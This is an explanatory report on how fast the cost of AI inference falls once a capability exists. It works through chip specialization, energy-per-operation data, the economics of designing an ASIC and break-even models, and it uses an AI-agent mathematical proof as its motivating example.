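# How fast inference costs fall once a capable algorithm is known

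## What the question asks and how to measure it

Inference is running a trained AI model to do work, such as answering a question, writing a program or searching for a proof. Training is the earlier computation that produces the model. A developer pays for training roughly once per model, but someone pays for inference every time the model is used. The inference cost of a given task tends to fall after a model first succeeds at it. Engineers find ways to get the same result with less computation, chips improve, and if demand is large enough, a company may design a chip for that one kind of work. How quickly and how far the cost falls determines how soon a capability that only a few organisations can afford comes into general use.

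OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of AI agents, copies of a model that work over many steps and can run code, settled a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. The answer came about 88 hours after launch, and the work used about 130 billion output tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one, the unit language models read and write). Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Few mathematicians have that budget. Since the same proof doesn't need to be found again, the useful question is when a problem of comparable difficulty will cost thousands of dollars to settle, or tens of dollars.

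### Chips, nodes and speed

Chip design involves a tradeoff between flexibility and efficiency. A general processor (CPU) can run any program, but it spends much of its energy fetching and scheduling instructions rather than doing arithmetic. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is still programmable but does many simple operations in parallel, which suits the large matrix multiplications in a neural network. An engineer can rewire the circuits of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) after manufacture to suit the algorithm, but it is slower and less dense than a chip with permanent wiring. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is the most specialized, built for one task or a narrow family of tasks. According to TechTarget, a CPU may support hundreds of instructions, while an ASIC can work with only a handful and use a fraction of the power.

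*AI Chips*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI chips by this same trade-off: high speed and efficiency on AI calculations in exchange for low speed and efficiency on others. CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter* applies the label to GPUs, FPGAs and some ASICs, so readers can infer little from it about how specialized a given chip is. Whoever orders an ASIC also pays a one-time expense up front to design the chip and prepare its manufacture. This is the design cost (in the trade, non-recurring engineering cost or NRE), and the chip may be worth very little if the algorithm changes.

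Chips also improve for a reason unrelated to specialization. Every few years manufacturers introduce a new process node, a generation of chip manufacturing that is labelled by a size in nanometres and fits in more transistors that use less energy. Comparing a new ASIC on a new node with an old GPU can therefore wrongly credit the whole difference to the specialized design. Writers for SIGARCH, a professional group of computer architects, divide the gain into the part that comes from better transistors and the chip specialization return, which measures how well the designers used the transistors they had. If a new chip does 12 times as much work per joule as an old one, and better transistors alone would have given a factor of 4, the chip specialization return is 3. Once transistors stop improving, most further gains from chip design will probably come from that return.

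Speed also needs two measures. Throughput is the work a machine completes per second over all its users, and latency is the time one user waits. Over its 88 hours, the Navier–Stokes effort averaged about 410,000 tokens a second across all agents. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would have needed some 41 years to produce as much. Operators raise throughput by batching users' requests. At each step the chip must fetch the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory, and one fetch can serve many users. In *The Economics of LLM Inference*, mlechner compares this to a painter who rotates through eight apartments while the coats dry. The whole job takes about 14 hours instead of 24, but the first tenant waits three or four times as long.

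Low latency costs extra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price per token. Two cost figures for the same model on the same hardware can therefore differ simply because one service responds more slowly.

### Cost, price and the newest model

The cost of running a task is what the operator spends on it, which is a share of the total cost of ownership (hardware, power, cooling and buildings over the machine's life). The price is what a customer pays. OpenAI calculates a customer's bill by multiplying the number of tokens in each category (input, cached input and output) by that category's rate and adding the results. Cached input, which is text the system has already processed and kept, is much cheaper. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists rates of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, the company's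 strongest public model at the time of the proof.

Outsiders can estimate only a price for the Navier–Stokes work, not OpenAI's cost, and they have to use the list price of a different model, Astra. The software developer Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used over all the problems it attempted would come to $15 million at that price, and added that the internal model's cost structure is unknown. The same calculation gives $6.5 million for the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes alone. It is unclear which figure is better, because OpenAI moved its agents onto Navier–Stokes only after they had solved an easier related problem, so some of the spending on other problems helped to find the proof.

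People often quote the price of the newest model as if it were the price of AI in general. That misleads, because the newest model usually does more than the last one and may use far more tokens to do it. Suppose, with invented numbers and a single rate for all tokens:

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Price per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, year 1 | $10 | 50,000 | $0.50 |
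| Newest model, year 2 | $4 | 400,000 | $1.60 |
| Small model, year 2, with the year-1 score | $1 | 60,000 | $0.06 |

The price per token of the best model has fallen by 60%, but a customer who always buys the best model now pays more than three times as much per task. If the operator's own cost per token is half the price in both years, its cost per task has risen by the same factor, from $0.25 to $0.80. A customer content with last year's quality pays about an eighth of what that quality cost last year. This last comparison uses the fixed-performance price, which is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given score or task done on a given date.

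Changes in token rates can understate or overstate the change in price per task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, divides the total bill for running its set of benchmarks by the number of tasks in them. It calls the result "cost per task", though in this report's terms it is a price. By this measure, Claude Fable 5.1 came to $3.76 per task, up from $3.14 for its predecessor. Anthropic had kept the main token rates the same and cut the rate for cached input by 75%, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found at the model's release that it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. GPT-6 Astra's token rates are 2.5 times those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put the increase per task at about 60% on a general index and 15% on a coding index, where Astra used a third as many tokens.

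Prices per task are comparable over time only if the tasks stay the same. In the same two reports, Fable 5.1 scored 66 at $3.76 per task on September 1 and 53 at $7.63 on September 9, evidently because the index had moved to harder tests in between.

Much of the growth in tokens is text that the customer never reads. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that, in runs with reasoning switched on, these hidden steps account for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens. Agents add more because they read files, run code and try again. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), an agentic coding task takes on average 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical reasoning question with a single answer. The extra tokens do not reliably lead to success. Problems that used more input had lower accuracy, probably because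 they were harder. *OckBench* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the outputs of reasoning models lengthen about fivefold a year.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, even as the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year.

### What makes a task cheaper

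Two lines of arithmetic keep the causes apart:

cost per task = operations per task × cost per operation

price per task = cost per task × (1 + margin)

A language model's operations per task are roughly the number of tokens it processes times the operations per token. The operator in the invented example spends $0.80 on a year-2 task and charges $1.60, a markup of 100%.

Better algorithms mainly reduce operations per task. A smaller model may reach the same score with fewer operations per token, or a better-trained one may reach the answer in fewer tokens. Better transistors reduce the cost per operation. Specialized circuits do too, because they use less energy and chip area on everything other than arithmetic. Competition changes only the seller's margin, but it can cut prices steeply in a year without technical progress, and a chip shortage can raise them.

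Because the factors multiply, a researcher who knows some of them can calculate the rest. Gundlach and colleagues did this with open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Many firms can sell the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the GPU time. Gundlach and colleagues took the difference between the price trends of closed and open models as the effect of competition, divided the open-model trend by the fall in hardware prices, and attributed the remainder to algorithms. That remainder would also include savings from software that keeps the same GPU busier, which lowers the cost per operation without changing the model.

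The factors in the formula are also not fully separable. Using numbers with fewer digits makes each operation cheaper, but only if someone has found a way to run the model on such numbers without losing accuracy, and the savings are largest when the chip has circuits for exactly that format. These savings depend on both the algorithm and the hardware, so any split between them is partly a convention.

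### The three quantities, and when the clock starts

We can compare the histories of Bitcoin mining, video compression, signal processing and AI using three quantities. The lag is the number of years between an algorithm proving valuable and the first chip specialized for it. The one-time gain is the factor by which cost or energy falls when the work first moves to such a chip. The later annual gain is the factor by which cost or energy falls each year after that. If the one-time gain is 20 and the later annual gain is 1.5, then five years after the move the task costs about 1/150 of what it did before.

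A one-time gain from specialization needs a stated baseline, because almost any ASIC looks far better than a CPU from the previous decade. The fairest comparison is with the best programmable chip of the same date and process node, running well-tuned software. A source that uses a weaker baseline overstates the gain from specialization. The gain in cost can also differ from the gain in energy, since a chip that saves a lot of power may still be expensive if its design cost is spread over only a few thousand units.

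The lag is harder to measure because it depends on the starting point. Suppose a researcher publishes an algorithm in 2008, the first working system runs in 2013, a company first makes money from it in 2017, and the first specialized chip goes into use in 2020. The lag is 12 years from publication, 7 from the working system, and 3 from the proof of commercial value. All three figures are correct, so a forecaster could support very different predictions by choosing among them.

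The best starting point for measuring the lag before a chip is built is the first proof of commercial value. Firms pay to design a chip when they expect enough demand to recover the cost. Before then, a delay mostly reflects doubt about whether the algorithm is useful, rather than how quickly engineers can build. There will probably be less doubt about a system that does human work than there was about a new compression method. However, historians may disagree about what counted as proof, and a confident company may start designing before the proof arrives, which makes the lag look very short or even negative. The dates of publication and of the first working system should therefore appear beside the main figure wherever a source gives them. Any starting date leaves a selection bias, because algorithms that never got a chip have no lag to measure, and the remaining cases are likely to be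 the ones where the economics were favourable.

### The gap

The gap is the number of years from the first system that does a human job at any price to the date when buyers can get that job done at a stated low price, with enough capacity for wide use. Each part needs a precise definition before anyone can forecast the gap.

For an occupation, the measurement must start when a system can do the whole job, whatever the price. Settling one famous problem is remarkable, but a mathematician also chooses problems, checks other people's work and teaches. The measure must also account for quality, because attempts with a low price can still be expensive per correct solution if most of them fail. *Cost-of-Pass* offers a suitable measure, the expected cost of one correct solution, and compares it with the cost of hiring a human expert. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct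 solution costs $8 on average, plus the cost of identifying which one is correct.

The answer depends on which price we choose to count as cheap. If a person does a day's work for $400 and the first system does it for $40,000, the price must fall a hundredfold to match the wage and a thousandfold to reach a tenth of it. Prices can fall that much quickly in narrow domains. The cost of achieving a similar score on one puzzle benchmark fell from an estimated $4,500 per task to $11.64 in a year, according to a note from the benchmark's organisers that Willison reproduced.

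Price records don't show whether there is enough capacity to meet demand. If ten million customers want a day's work at $40 and the world has enough chips to serve only ten thousand of them, the seller will ration access or raise its margin, and the listed price is for a service most of them cannot get. Capacity is also why the gap and the lag need not shrink together. Better algorithms on ordinary GPUs might close the gap before any specialized chip exists. If a specialized chip does arrive early, it will do little to widen use until factories can make enough of it.

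## Experiments that run one task on general and on specialized hardware

The one-time gain from a specialized chip is easiest to measure when one group of engineers changes only the chip's design and keeps the task and process node the same. Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2010) did this in *Understanding sources of inefficiency in general-purpose chips* by turning an ordinary processor step by step into a video encoder.

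### Where the energy goes

To add two numbers, a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it (works out which circuits to use), reads the numbers, adds them and stores the result. The numbers usually sit in a register file, a very small store next to the arithmetic circuits. If they don't, the processor has to read them from larger on-chip memory (SRAM) or from separate memory chips (DRAM), which takes far more energy. Pedram, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era*, give these figures for 16-bit numbers on a 45 nm process, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

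| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Multiple of one addition |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.18 | 1 |
| Multiplication | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Access to a 16-word register file | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| Access to a 4,000-word SRAM | 8 | 44 |
| Access to a 32,000-word SRAM | 11 | 61 |
| Access to DRAM | 640 | 3,556 |

One DRAM access uses about as much energy as 1,000 multiplications. The table also leaves out the energy used to handle each instruction. On the older 90 nm process that Hameed and colleagues used, a simple processor spent about 140 picojoules per instruction, while the 8-bit and 16-bit operations in video compression need well under 1 picojoule. The arithmetic unit alone used around 5 picojoules, more than these operations needed, partly because its circuits were wide enough for much larger numbers.

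Engineers reduce this overhead by making each instruction do more. With SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), one instruction might add 16 pairs of numbers at once. If the overhead stays at 140 picojoules however many operations the instruction performs, then:

energy per operation = energy of the bare operation + 140 / operations per instruction

For a bare operation of 0.5 picojoules, this comes to 140.5 picojoules per operation one at a time, 9.25 with 16 at a time and about 1.05 with 256 at a time. Going from 1 to 16 cuts the energy by a factor of 15, and going from 16 to 256 cuts it by another factor of 9. Floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers, takes roughly ten times as much energy per bare operation. At 5 picojoules, going from 16 to 256 cuts the total by a factor of only 2.5. These numbers are rough, because a wider instruction moves more data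 and so has somewhat more overhead. But they explain why specialized circuits gain most on very simple operations, and probably part of the appeal of low-precision numbers in AI chips.

### From a processor to a video encoder

Hameed and colleagues chose H.264, a video compression standard, because existing commercial ASICs for it could serve as a benchmark. An H.264 encoder cuts each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and searches an earlier frame for the closest match to each block. It can then store each block's movement and its small difference from the match instead of the whole picture.

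At the start, the general processor used about 500 times as much energy per frame as the ASIC. In a revised version of the paper, Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011) put the ASIC at 4 millijoules per 720p frame (1280 by 720 pixels), running at 30 frames a second. A Pentium 4, a desktop processor, used 2,023 millijoules per frame and ran at 11 frames a second with heavily tuned software. Both sets of figures involve some scaling, the ASIC's from a 180 nm process to 90 nm and the Pentium's from a smaller picture. The Pentium's software also took shortcuts that made its compression 20% less efficient, so the comparison slightly favors the Pentium.

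The experiment began with four simple processors on one chip, which also used about 500 times as much energy as the ASIC. Adding processors would have increased the speed but not reduced the energy used per frame. There was no single obvious source of waste to remove. Eliminating instruction fetching would have improved the chip's efficiency by less than a third. Even if everything except the arithmetic units had used no energy, the chip's energy use would have fallen only by a factor of 20.

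The group first made changes that would help many kinds of program. They added SIMD instructions that handled up to 18 operations at once, let the processor issue two or three instructions per cycle, narrowed the circuits to fit the data and fused some common sequences of operations. The 2010 paper reports that these changes made the task run 10 times faster and cut its energy use by a factor of 7. The 2011 version revises those figures to 14 and 10. Around 90% of the remaining energy still went to overhead.

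They then designed circuits around the algorithm. For the block search, they built a unit that compares 256 pairs of pixels in one cycle. Its custom storage can shift the entire comparison image by one pixel in any direction, so nearly all the data for the next comparison is already in place. This design made the search 200 to 300 times faster and more energy-efficient than on the original processors.

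The last stage of encoding, which packs the results into as few bits as possible, needed a different approach because each step depends on the one before. It used only 1.7% of the energy at the start, but leaving it unchanged would have limited the total saving to a factor of about 59. The group rewrote the algorithm so that encoding each symbol took five instructions, and cut the stage's energy by a factor of 8.

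The slides from the conference talk by Hameed and colleagues contain most of the figures for a comparison of the designs:

| Design | Energy per frame, relative to the ASIC | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Four general processors | about 500 times | 250 times slower |
| After broadly useful changes | about 50 times | 25 times slower |
| After algorithm-specific changes | within 3 times | about equal |

The 500-fold gap in energy breaks down into a factor of 7 to 10 from generic changes, 16 to 25 from changes that required knowing the algorithm, and about 3 that the customized processor never eliminated. Engineers who knew nothing about video could have made most of the generic changes. These changes saved most of the energy in absolute terms, because a tenfold reduction leaves only 10% of the original energy use for later work to cut.

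Compared with a well-designed programmable chip, which already has the generic parallelism, the one-time gain in this experiment is about 50-fold rather than 500-fold. GPUs are also highly parallel, so an AI chip that beats a CPU by a factor of hundreds may have a much smaller advantage over a GPU.

Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), an ASIC for neural networks, applies the same idea to matrix multiplication. Its 256-by-256 grid of multipliers passes numbers directly from one multiplier to the next, without returning them to memory between steps. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, says the grid reuses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per computation by more than a factor of 10.

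A chip that runs a family of related algorithms can still capture most of the gain from specialization. *Convolution Engine*, a follow-up by the same research group, describes a programmable processor for image and video algorithms that slide a small window across a picture. In simulations, it used 8 to 15 times less energy than a SIMD processor on most of them and came within a factor of 2 to 3 of units customized for a single algorithm. It did worse on one program that rebuilds colour from camera data, because much of that program's work was loading and storing pixels. The same paper compares a GPU with a small SIMD unit on the block search. The GPU was 40 times faster but used 30 times as much energy, so using parallelism to increase speed doesn't necessarily save energy.

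Neither experiment can show how long industry takes to move to specialized hardware. Hameed and colleagues worked with a finished standard, H.264, and had a working ASIC design to compare against. They needed only two or three special units for each part of the algorithm, but they had to understand both the algorithm and the hardware thoroughly to identify them. In a new field, engineers have to acquire that understanding first, and may have to do so again when the algorithm changes. Partly for this reason, the group kept the special units inside a programmable processor, where developers could still modify the algorithm.

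### Memory limits the gain

Video encoding suits specialization because the same few pixels are used in many calculations. Pedram and colleagues point out that the memory system uses well over half the power in an ordinary computer. Replacing only the arithmetic and control circuits would therefore cut power use by less than a factor of 2, however good the replacement was.

Better algorithms can reduce this traffic before anyone designs a chip. A simple program that multiplies two *n* by *n* matrices rereads one of them *n* times, for about *n*³ memory accesses. Splitting the matrices into *b* by *b* blocks that fit on the chip reduces this to 2*n*³/*b* + 2*n*². With *n* = 1,000 and *b* = 100, that is 22 million accesses instead of a billion. For this kind of program, Pedram and colleagues calculated that adding up to 100 square millimetres of well-organised on-chip memory cuts the memory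 energy per multiply-and-add from 1,000 picojoules to around 20.

The same calculation applies to language models. Suppose a chip uses 640 picojoules to fetch a 16-bit weight from DRAM, then 0.8 picojoules to do one multiplication and one addition with it. Arithmetic circuits that used no energy would save only about 0.1% of the total. If 1,000 users share the fetch, it takes 0.64 picojoules per user, and arithmetic becomes more than half of the total. These figures ignore the energy used by on-chip memory and control. Specialized arithmetic circuits therefore save a much larger share of the energy for an operator that runs large batches than for one that serves each user separately for speed.

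As transistors have improved, memory access has come to use even more energy relative to arithmetic. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), the energy of a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 picojoules at 45 nm to 1.31 at 7 nm, while a 64-bit access to off-chip memory stayed at about 1,300. One access therefore uses as much energy as about 1,000 operations at 7 nm, up from about 350 at 45 nm.

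### Separating design from transistors

The video experiment measures what happens when work first moves to specialized circuits. To find out how much those circuits improve afterwards, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, calculate the chip specialization return described in the previous section:

chip specialization return = total gain / gain predicted from transistors

The total gain comes from published results, such as frames per second or calculations per joule. For the prediction, which is harder to obtain, Fuchs and Wentzlaff collected data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and fitted curves that relate a chip's size, process node, clock speed and power limit to the number of transistors it can keep active. In their model, an 800-square-millimetre chip at 5 nm could do about 1,000 times as much work as a small 45 nm chip, but an 800-watt power limit reduces that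 to about 300 times because the chip can't use all of its transistors at once.

The paper's opening example is bitcoin mining, where performance per unit of chip area rose 510-fold across several generations of ASIC. Better transistors account for a factor of 307, so the return from specialization is 510 / 307, or about 1.7.

The graphics results are similar. In five benchmarks from three popular games, frame rates rose 4- to 6-fold over six years, but the return from design was only 0.95 to 1.44. The return was lowest for *Crysis 3*, where frame rates rose 4.15-fold, slightly less than the 4.4-fold gain expected from the transistors alone. Total performance grew by 27 to 34% a year, while the contribution from design ranged from a slight loss to 6%. Over a longer span of GPU designs, from 65 nm to 16 nm, frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold and the return was 1.0 to 1.6. The first designs on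 a new node often had a lower return than mature designs on the old one, but later designs caught up.

These low returns are compatible with the large gain in the video experiment because Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared each GPU with an earlier GPU. The earlier GPU already had specialized graphics circuits, so their baseline includes the one-time gain from specialization. They conclude that a new type of chip gives a one-time boost and that most later improvement comes from better transistors. They also found little or no return for the best recent video decoder designs.

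Fuchs and Wentzlaff examined published FPGA designs for two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, on 28 nm and 20 nm chips. Performance improved by about 24 times for AlexNet and 9 times for VGG-16, a larger network that is harder to fit on the chip. The return reached 6 in both cases. If reaching it took the full four years of their data, design contributed roughly 57% a year, far more than in graphics. For the fastest designs, however, the return had stopped rising, and the extra speed came from using more of the FPGA.

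The factor of 6 overstates what circuit design achieved, because it also includes gains from better algorithms. One team used a mathematical shortcut, the Winograd transform, to reduce the work in the steps of AlexNet that slide 3-by-3 filters across an image. In the previous section's formula for cost per task, that lowers the number of operations rather than the cost of each one. Early designs by small research teams may also have been poor, which would make later ones look better. It still seems plausible that a young field offers larger design gains than a mature one, since engineers haven't yet tried most of the options.

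In their article for SIGARCH, Fuchs and Wentzlaff argue that the properties that make a task suitable for a specialized chip also make the gains from specialization run out quickly. A fixed algorithm leaves few ways to rearrange the circuits. A highly parallel task improves mostly by adding more copies of the same circuit, which takes more transistors. *The Accelerator Wall* supports the point about transistors with simulations of 16 small programs, in which parallel copies were the main source of extra speed and newer process nodes were the main source of energy savings.

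### Projected limits and later chips

Fuchs and Wentzlaff then estimated how much further each type of chip could improve before transistors stopped getting better, which they assumed would happen at 5 nm. They fitted one curve to the best existing designs on the assumption that performance grows in proportion to what the transistors allow, and another on the assumption of diminishing returns.

| Type of chip | Further gain in performance | Further gain in energy efficiency |
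|---|---|---|
| Graphics on GPUs | 1.4 to 2.5 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Image-recognition networks on FPGAs | 2.1 to 3.4 times | 2.7 to 3.5 times |

These limits are less certain than their narrow ranges suggest. For video decoders, the same two curves give 3 to 130 times more performance, so the estimate can depend heavily on which curve is right.

The assumption about transistors has already proved wrong. Manufacturers have put 3 nm and 2 nm processes into production since 2019, so chips have more room to improve than projected. Gains also remain large in at least one case. Google Cloud reports a fivefold increase in utilized computing performance from TPU v5p to Ironwood, a later chip in the same family. Over the same step, carbon emissions per operation, including those from manufacturing, fell by a factor of 3.7, compared with 1.2 from TPU v4 to v5p.

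Google's fivefold gain for TPUs is more than all the remaining improvement that Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected for neural networks on FPGAs. It doesn't contradict their projection, because TPUs are ASICs and the gain combines better transistors with better design. If better transistors alone would have given a factor of 2.5, the return from better design would be a factor of 2, but if they would have given the full factor of 5, design would have added nothing.

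The FPGA projection also assumed that people would keep running AlexNet and VGG-16. Much of the demand has since moved to language models, which run mainly on GPUs and ASICs. A limit for one algorithm on one type of chip may therefore be a poor guide to a field where both keep changing.

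## Cost models of when a specialized chip is worth building

A company that designs its own chip recovers the design cost only through cheaper computation later. In *Moonwalk*, Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017) modelled both the design cost and the later savings for data centres that mine two digital currencies, convert video between formats or run neural networks.

### What a design costs

Khazraee and colleagues divide the design cost mainly into labour, tools, licensed blocks and masks. Labour covers the engineers who describe the circuits in code, test the code and turn it into a physical layout. Tools are the software these engineers use. A licence for layout software costs $20,000 a month, which is more than it costs to employ the engineer who uses it. Licensed blocks are ready-made circuits from other companies, such as the interface between a chip and its DRAM. Masks are the patterned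 plates that a factory uses to print each layer of the chip.

A set of masks cost about $65,000 at 250 nm and $5.7 million at 16 nm. Licensed blocks also cost more on newer nodes. For example, the electrical part of a DRAM interface went from $175,000 at 65 nm to $750,000 at 16 nm. Layout labour per logic gate doubled between 28 nm and 16 nm, but the labour of describing and testing the circuits hardly depends on the node. A bitcoin chip needs almost no licensed blocks, so masks made up nearly 90% of its $6.5 million design cost at 16 nm. For a video chip at 250 nm, masks were only 3% of the $2.2 million design cost.

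Estimates for current nodes are far higher. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports an estimate by the consultancy IBS for a fairly large 2 nm chip. The $725 million includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (checking the design before manufacture). TrendForce, a market research firm, reports about $50 million for a 28 nm chip. The figures for 3 to 7 nm below come from VBsemi, a component vendor, and are less reliable.

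| Process node | Set of masks | Neural-network chip in the 2017 model | Industry estimate for one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | $65,000 | – | – |
| 65 nm | $700,000 | – | – |
| 40 nm | $1.25 million | $3.3 million | – |
| 28 nm | $2.25 million | $4.3 million | $50 million |
| 16 nm | $5.7 million | $8.6 million | – |
| 7 nm | – | – | $249 million |
| 5 nm | – | – | $449 million |
| 3 nm | – | – | $581 million |
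| 2 nm | – | – | $725 million |

The last two columns differ by a factor of about 12 at 28 nm, so the jump from $8.6 million to $249 million is mostly due to differences in what the estimates include. The chips in the 2017 model consist of many copies of one small block, which engineers lay out once, and the budget includes only a few months of software work. A simple, repetitive design at 2 nm would probably cost well under $725 million. Removing software alone lowers the IBS figure to $411 million.

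### The two-for-two rule

Suppose an operator would spend *B* to do some work on general chips, and a specialized chip does the same work at 1/*s* of the cost. Then:

saving = *B* × (1 − 1/*s*)

The chip breaks even when the saving equals the design cost *D*, which happens when:

*B* / *D* = *s* / (*s* − 1)

For *s* = 2 the right-hand side is 2. This is Khazraee and colleagues' two-for-two rule, under which a chip at least breaks even if it halves the cost of a computation that would otherwise cost twice as much as designing the chip. In their example, YouTube spends $30 million a year on converting video and could design a chip for $10 million. Halving the conversion cost saves $15 million in the first year, or $5 million after paying for the design.

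Increasing *s* from 2 to 10 raises the first-year saving to $27 million, which is less than double. A slightly better chip is worth building only at very high volume. With *s* = 1.1, it breaks even only if the operator would otherwise have spent 11 times the design cost.

Both *B* and *s* refer to total cost of ownership, so a chip that halves the electricity bill but costs as much to buy as a GPU has an *s* below 2. Total cost also includes the seller's margin. A company that designs its own chip stops paying the GPU maker's margin, so it can save money even if the chip is technically no better than a GPU, provided its manufacturing partners don't charge a similar margin.

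### Why older nodes often win

In the 2017 model, specialized chips beat general ones by so much that *s* hardly mattered, and design cost was the main obstacle. Khazraee and colleagues therefore recommend giving up some efficiency for a cheaper design. Their neural-network chip shows this trade-off. The 40 nm range below is theirs, and the other two ranges follow from the same costs.

| Node | Design cost | Cost of the work, relative to a GPU | Cheapest choice if the GPU bill would be |
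|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | $3.3 million | 1/175 | $3 million to $326 million |
| 28 nm | $4.3 million | 1/397 | $326 million to about $2.9 billion |
| 16 nm | $8.6 million | 1/989 | above about $2.9 billion |

For work that would cost $100 million on GPUs, the 40 nm chip brings the total to $3.8 million, including the design. The 16 nm chip is more than five times as efficient, but its total is $8.7 million. The 40 nm chip already cuts the running cost 175-fold, to about $0.6 million, so the 16 nm chip can't save enough to cover its higher design cost.

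Newer nodes also save less energy for a given increase in mask cost than older ones did. From 250 nm to 90 nm, masks became 8.6 times as expensive while the energy per operation fell 17-fold. From 65 nm to 16 nm, masks became 8.1 times as expensive, but the energy per operation fell only about 6-fold, mainly because manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage much.

I would not carry this advice over to language models.

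The GPU in that comparison, Nvidia's Tesla K20X, had no circuits designed for neural networks. Current AI GPUs do, and they are made on recent manufacturing processes. Making a chip at 28 nm instead of 16 nm multiplies the energy per operation by 2.2, which cancels a twofold advantage from better design.

### How long the advantage lasts

The two-for-two rule has no clock in it. General chips keep improving, and if they get better by a factor *g* each year, they catch up with a frozen design that started *s* times better after:

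catch-up time = ln(*s*) / ln(*g*)

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, cite US government estimates of how fast the performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved. Putting those rates into the formula gives:

| Initial advantage | 48% a year (2000–2004) | 29% a year (2004–2008) | 8% a year (2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 years | 2.7 years | 9 years |
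| 10 times | 5.9 years | 9 years | 30 years |
| 100 times | 12 years | 18 years | 60 years |

The saving also shrinks as general chips improve. In the YouTube example with *s* = 2, suppose the company could always rent the newest general chips instead. If those chips improve by 48% a year, the saving totals only about $12 million before they catch up, barely more than the $10 million design cost. If they improve by 8% a year, it totals about $60 million.

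Design time shortens the period in which a specialized chip has an advantage. If engineers measure a twofold advantage when they start and the project takes two years, the advantage is gone by the time the chip is finished if general-purpose chips improve 48% a year, but lasts another seven years if they improve 8% a year. A company can renew its lead by redesigning the chip on a newer node, but it pays most of the design cost again. *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing* (Xie, Davidson and colleagues, 2018) notes that mask costs and the long time to market rule out fast, incremental revisions.

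A change of algorithm can shorten the chip's useful life. With *s* = 2 and a design cost of $725 million, the operator needs $1.45 billion of work to break even if the algorithm lasts one year after the chip arrives, or about $480 million a year if it lasts three years.

### Slower general chips and smaller markets

Thompson and Spanuth used a related model to explain why specialized chips became more attractive after about 2005. A buyer can spend the price of one specialized chip on a series of general chips, each better than the last. The specialized chip wins if it does more computation over the period that the series would cover. At break-even:

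*s* = (e^(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*), where *r* = ln(*g*)

*T* = (*m* / 2) × (1 + *D* / (*cN*))

Here *T* is the number of years the buyer must use the specialized chip, *m* is the time between replacements of a general chip (4 years), *c* is the manufacturing cost per chip ($50) and *N* is the number of specialized chips made. For *D* they used $30 million, their figure for a design on an older node. A larger *N* spreads the design cost more thinly, which lowers the price and shortens *T*. The break-even volumes are:

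| Advantage of the specialized chip | General chips improve 48% a year | General chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |
| 10 times | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| 100 times | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |

The direction is convincing, but the low volumes in the right-hand column aren't realistic, because they require using each chip for longer than most machines or algorithms last. By the second equation, each chip would have to be used for 17 years in a run of 81,000 and for 82 years in a run of 15,000.

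A data centre can also buy several general chips at once instead of one after another. If it keeps both kinds of chip for the same four years, the specialized one is cheaper for the same work when its price is less than *s* times that of a general chip. With the same inputs, the break-even volume is 200,000 chips for a twofold advantage and about 32,000 for a tenfold one. The rate of general progress then matters mainly because slower progress lengthens the catch-up time, which gives the company more years to sell or use the same design.

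The cost of rewriting software raises all of these thresholds. Thompson and Spanuth assume $11 per line to rewrite a program for a new chip, or about $1 million for 100,000 lines and $500 million for something the size of Microsoft Office. They also cite the Cell processor, developed by IBM, Sony and Toshiba, which had its first major use in the PlayStation 3 in 2006. Its makers dropped the line three years later, partly because it was hard to program. Rewriting costs also give a company that has already moved its software to a new chip a reason to stay with it.

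### Applying the rule to AI inference

In June 2026, OpenAI and the chip designer Broadcom announced Jalapeño, OpenAI's first inference chip, which OpenAI plans to deploy "at gigawatt scale" over several generations. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity costs about $700 million a year, nearly as much as the IBS estimate for an entire 2 nm design. The chips and buildings would probably cost much more than the electricity.

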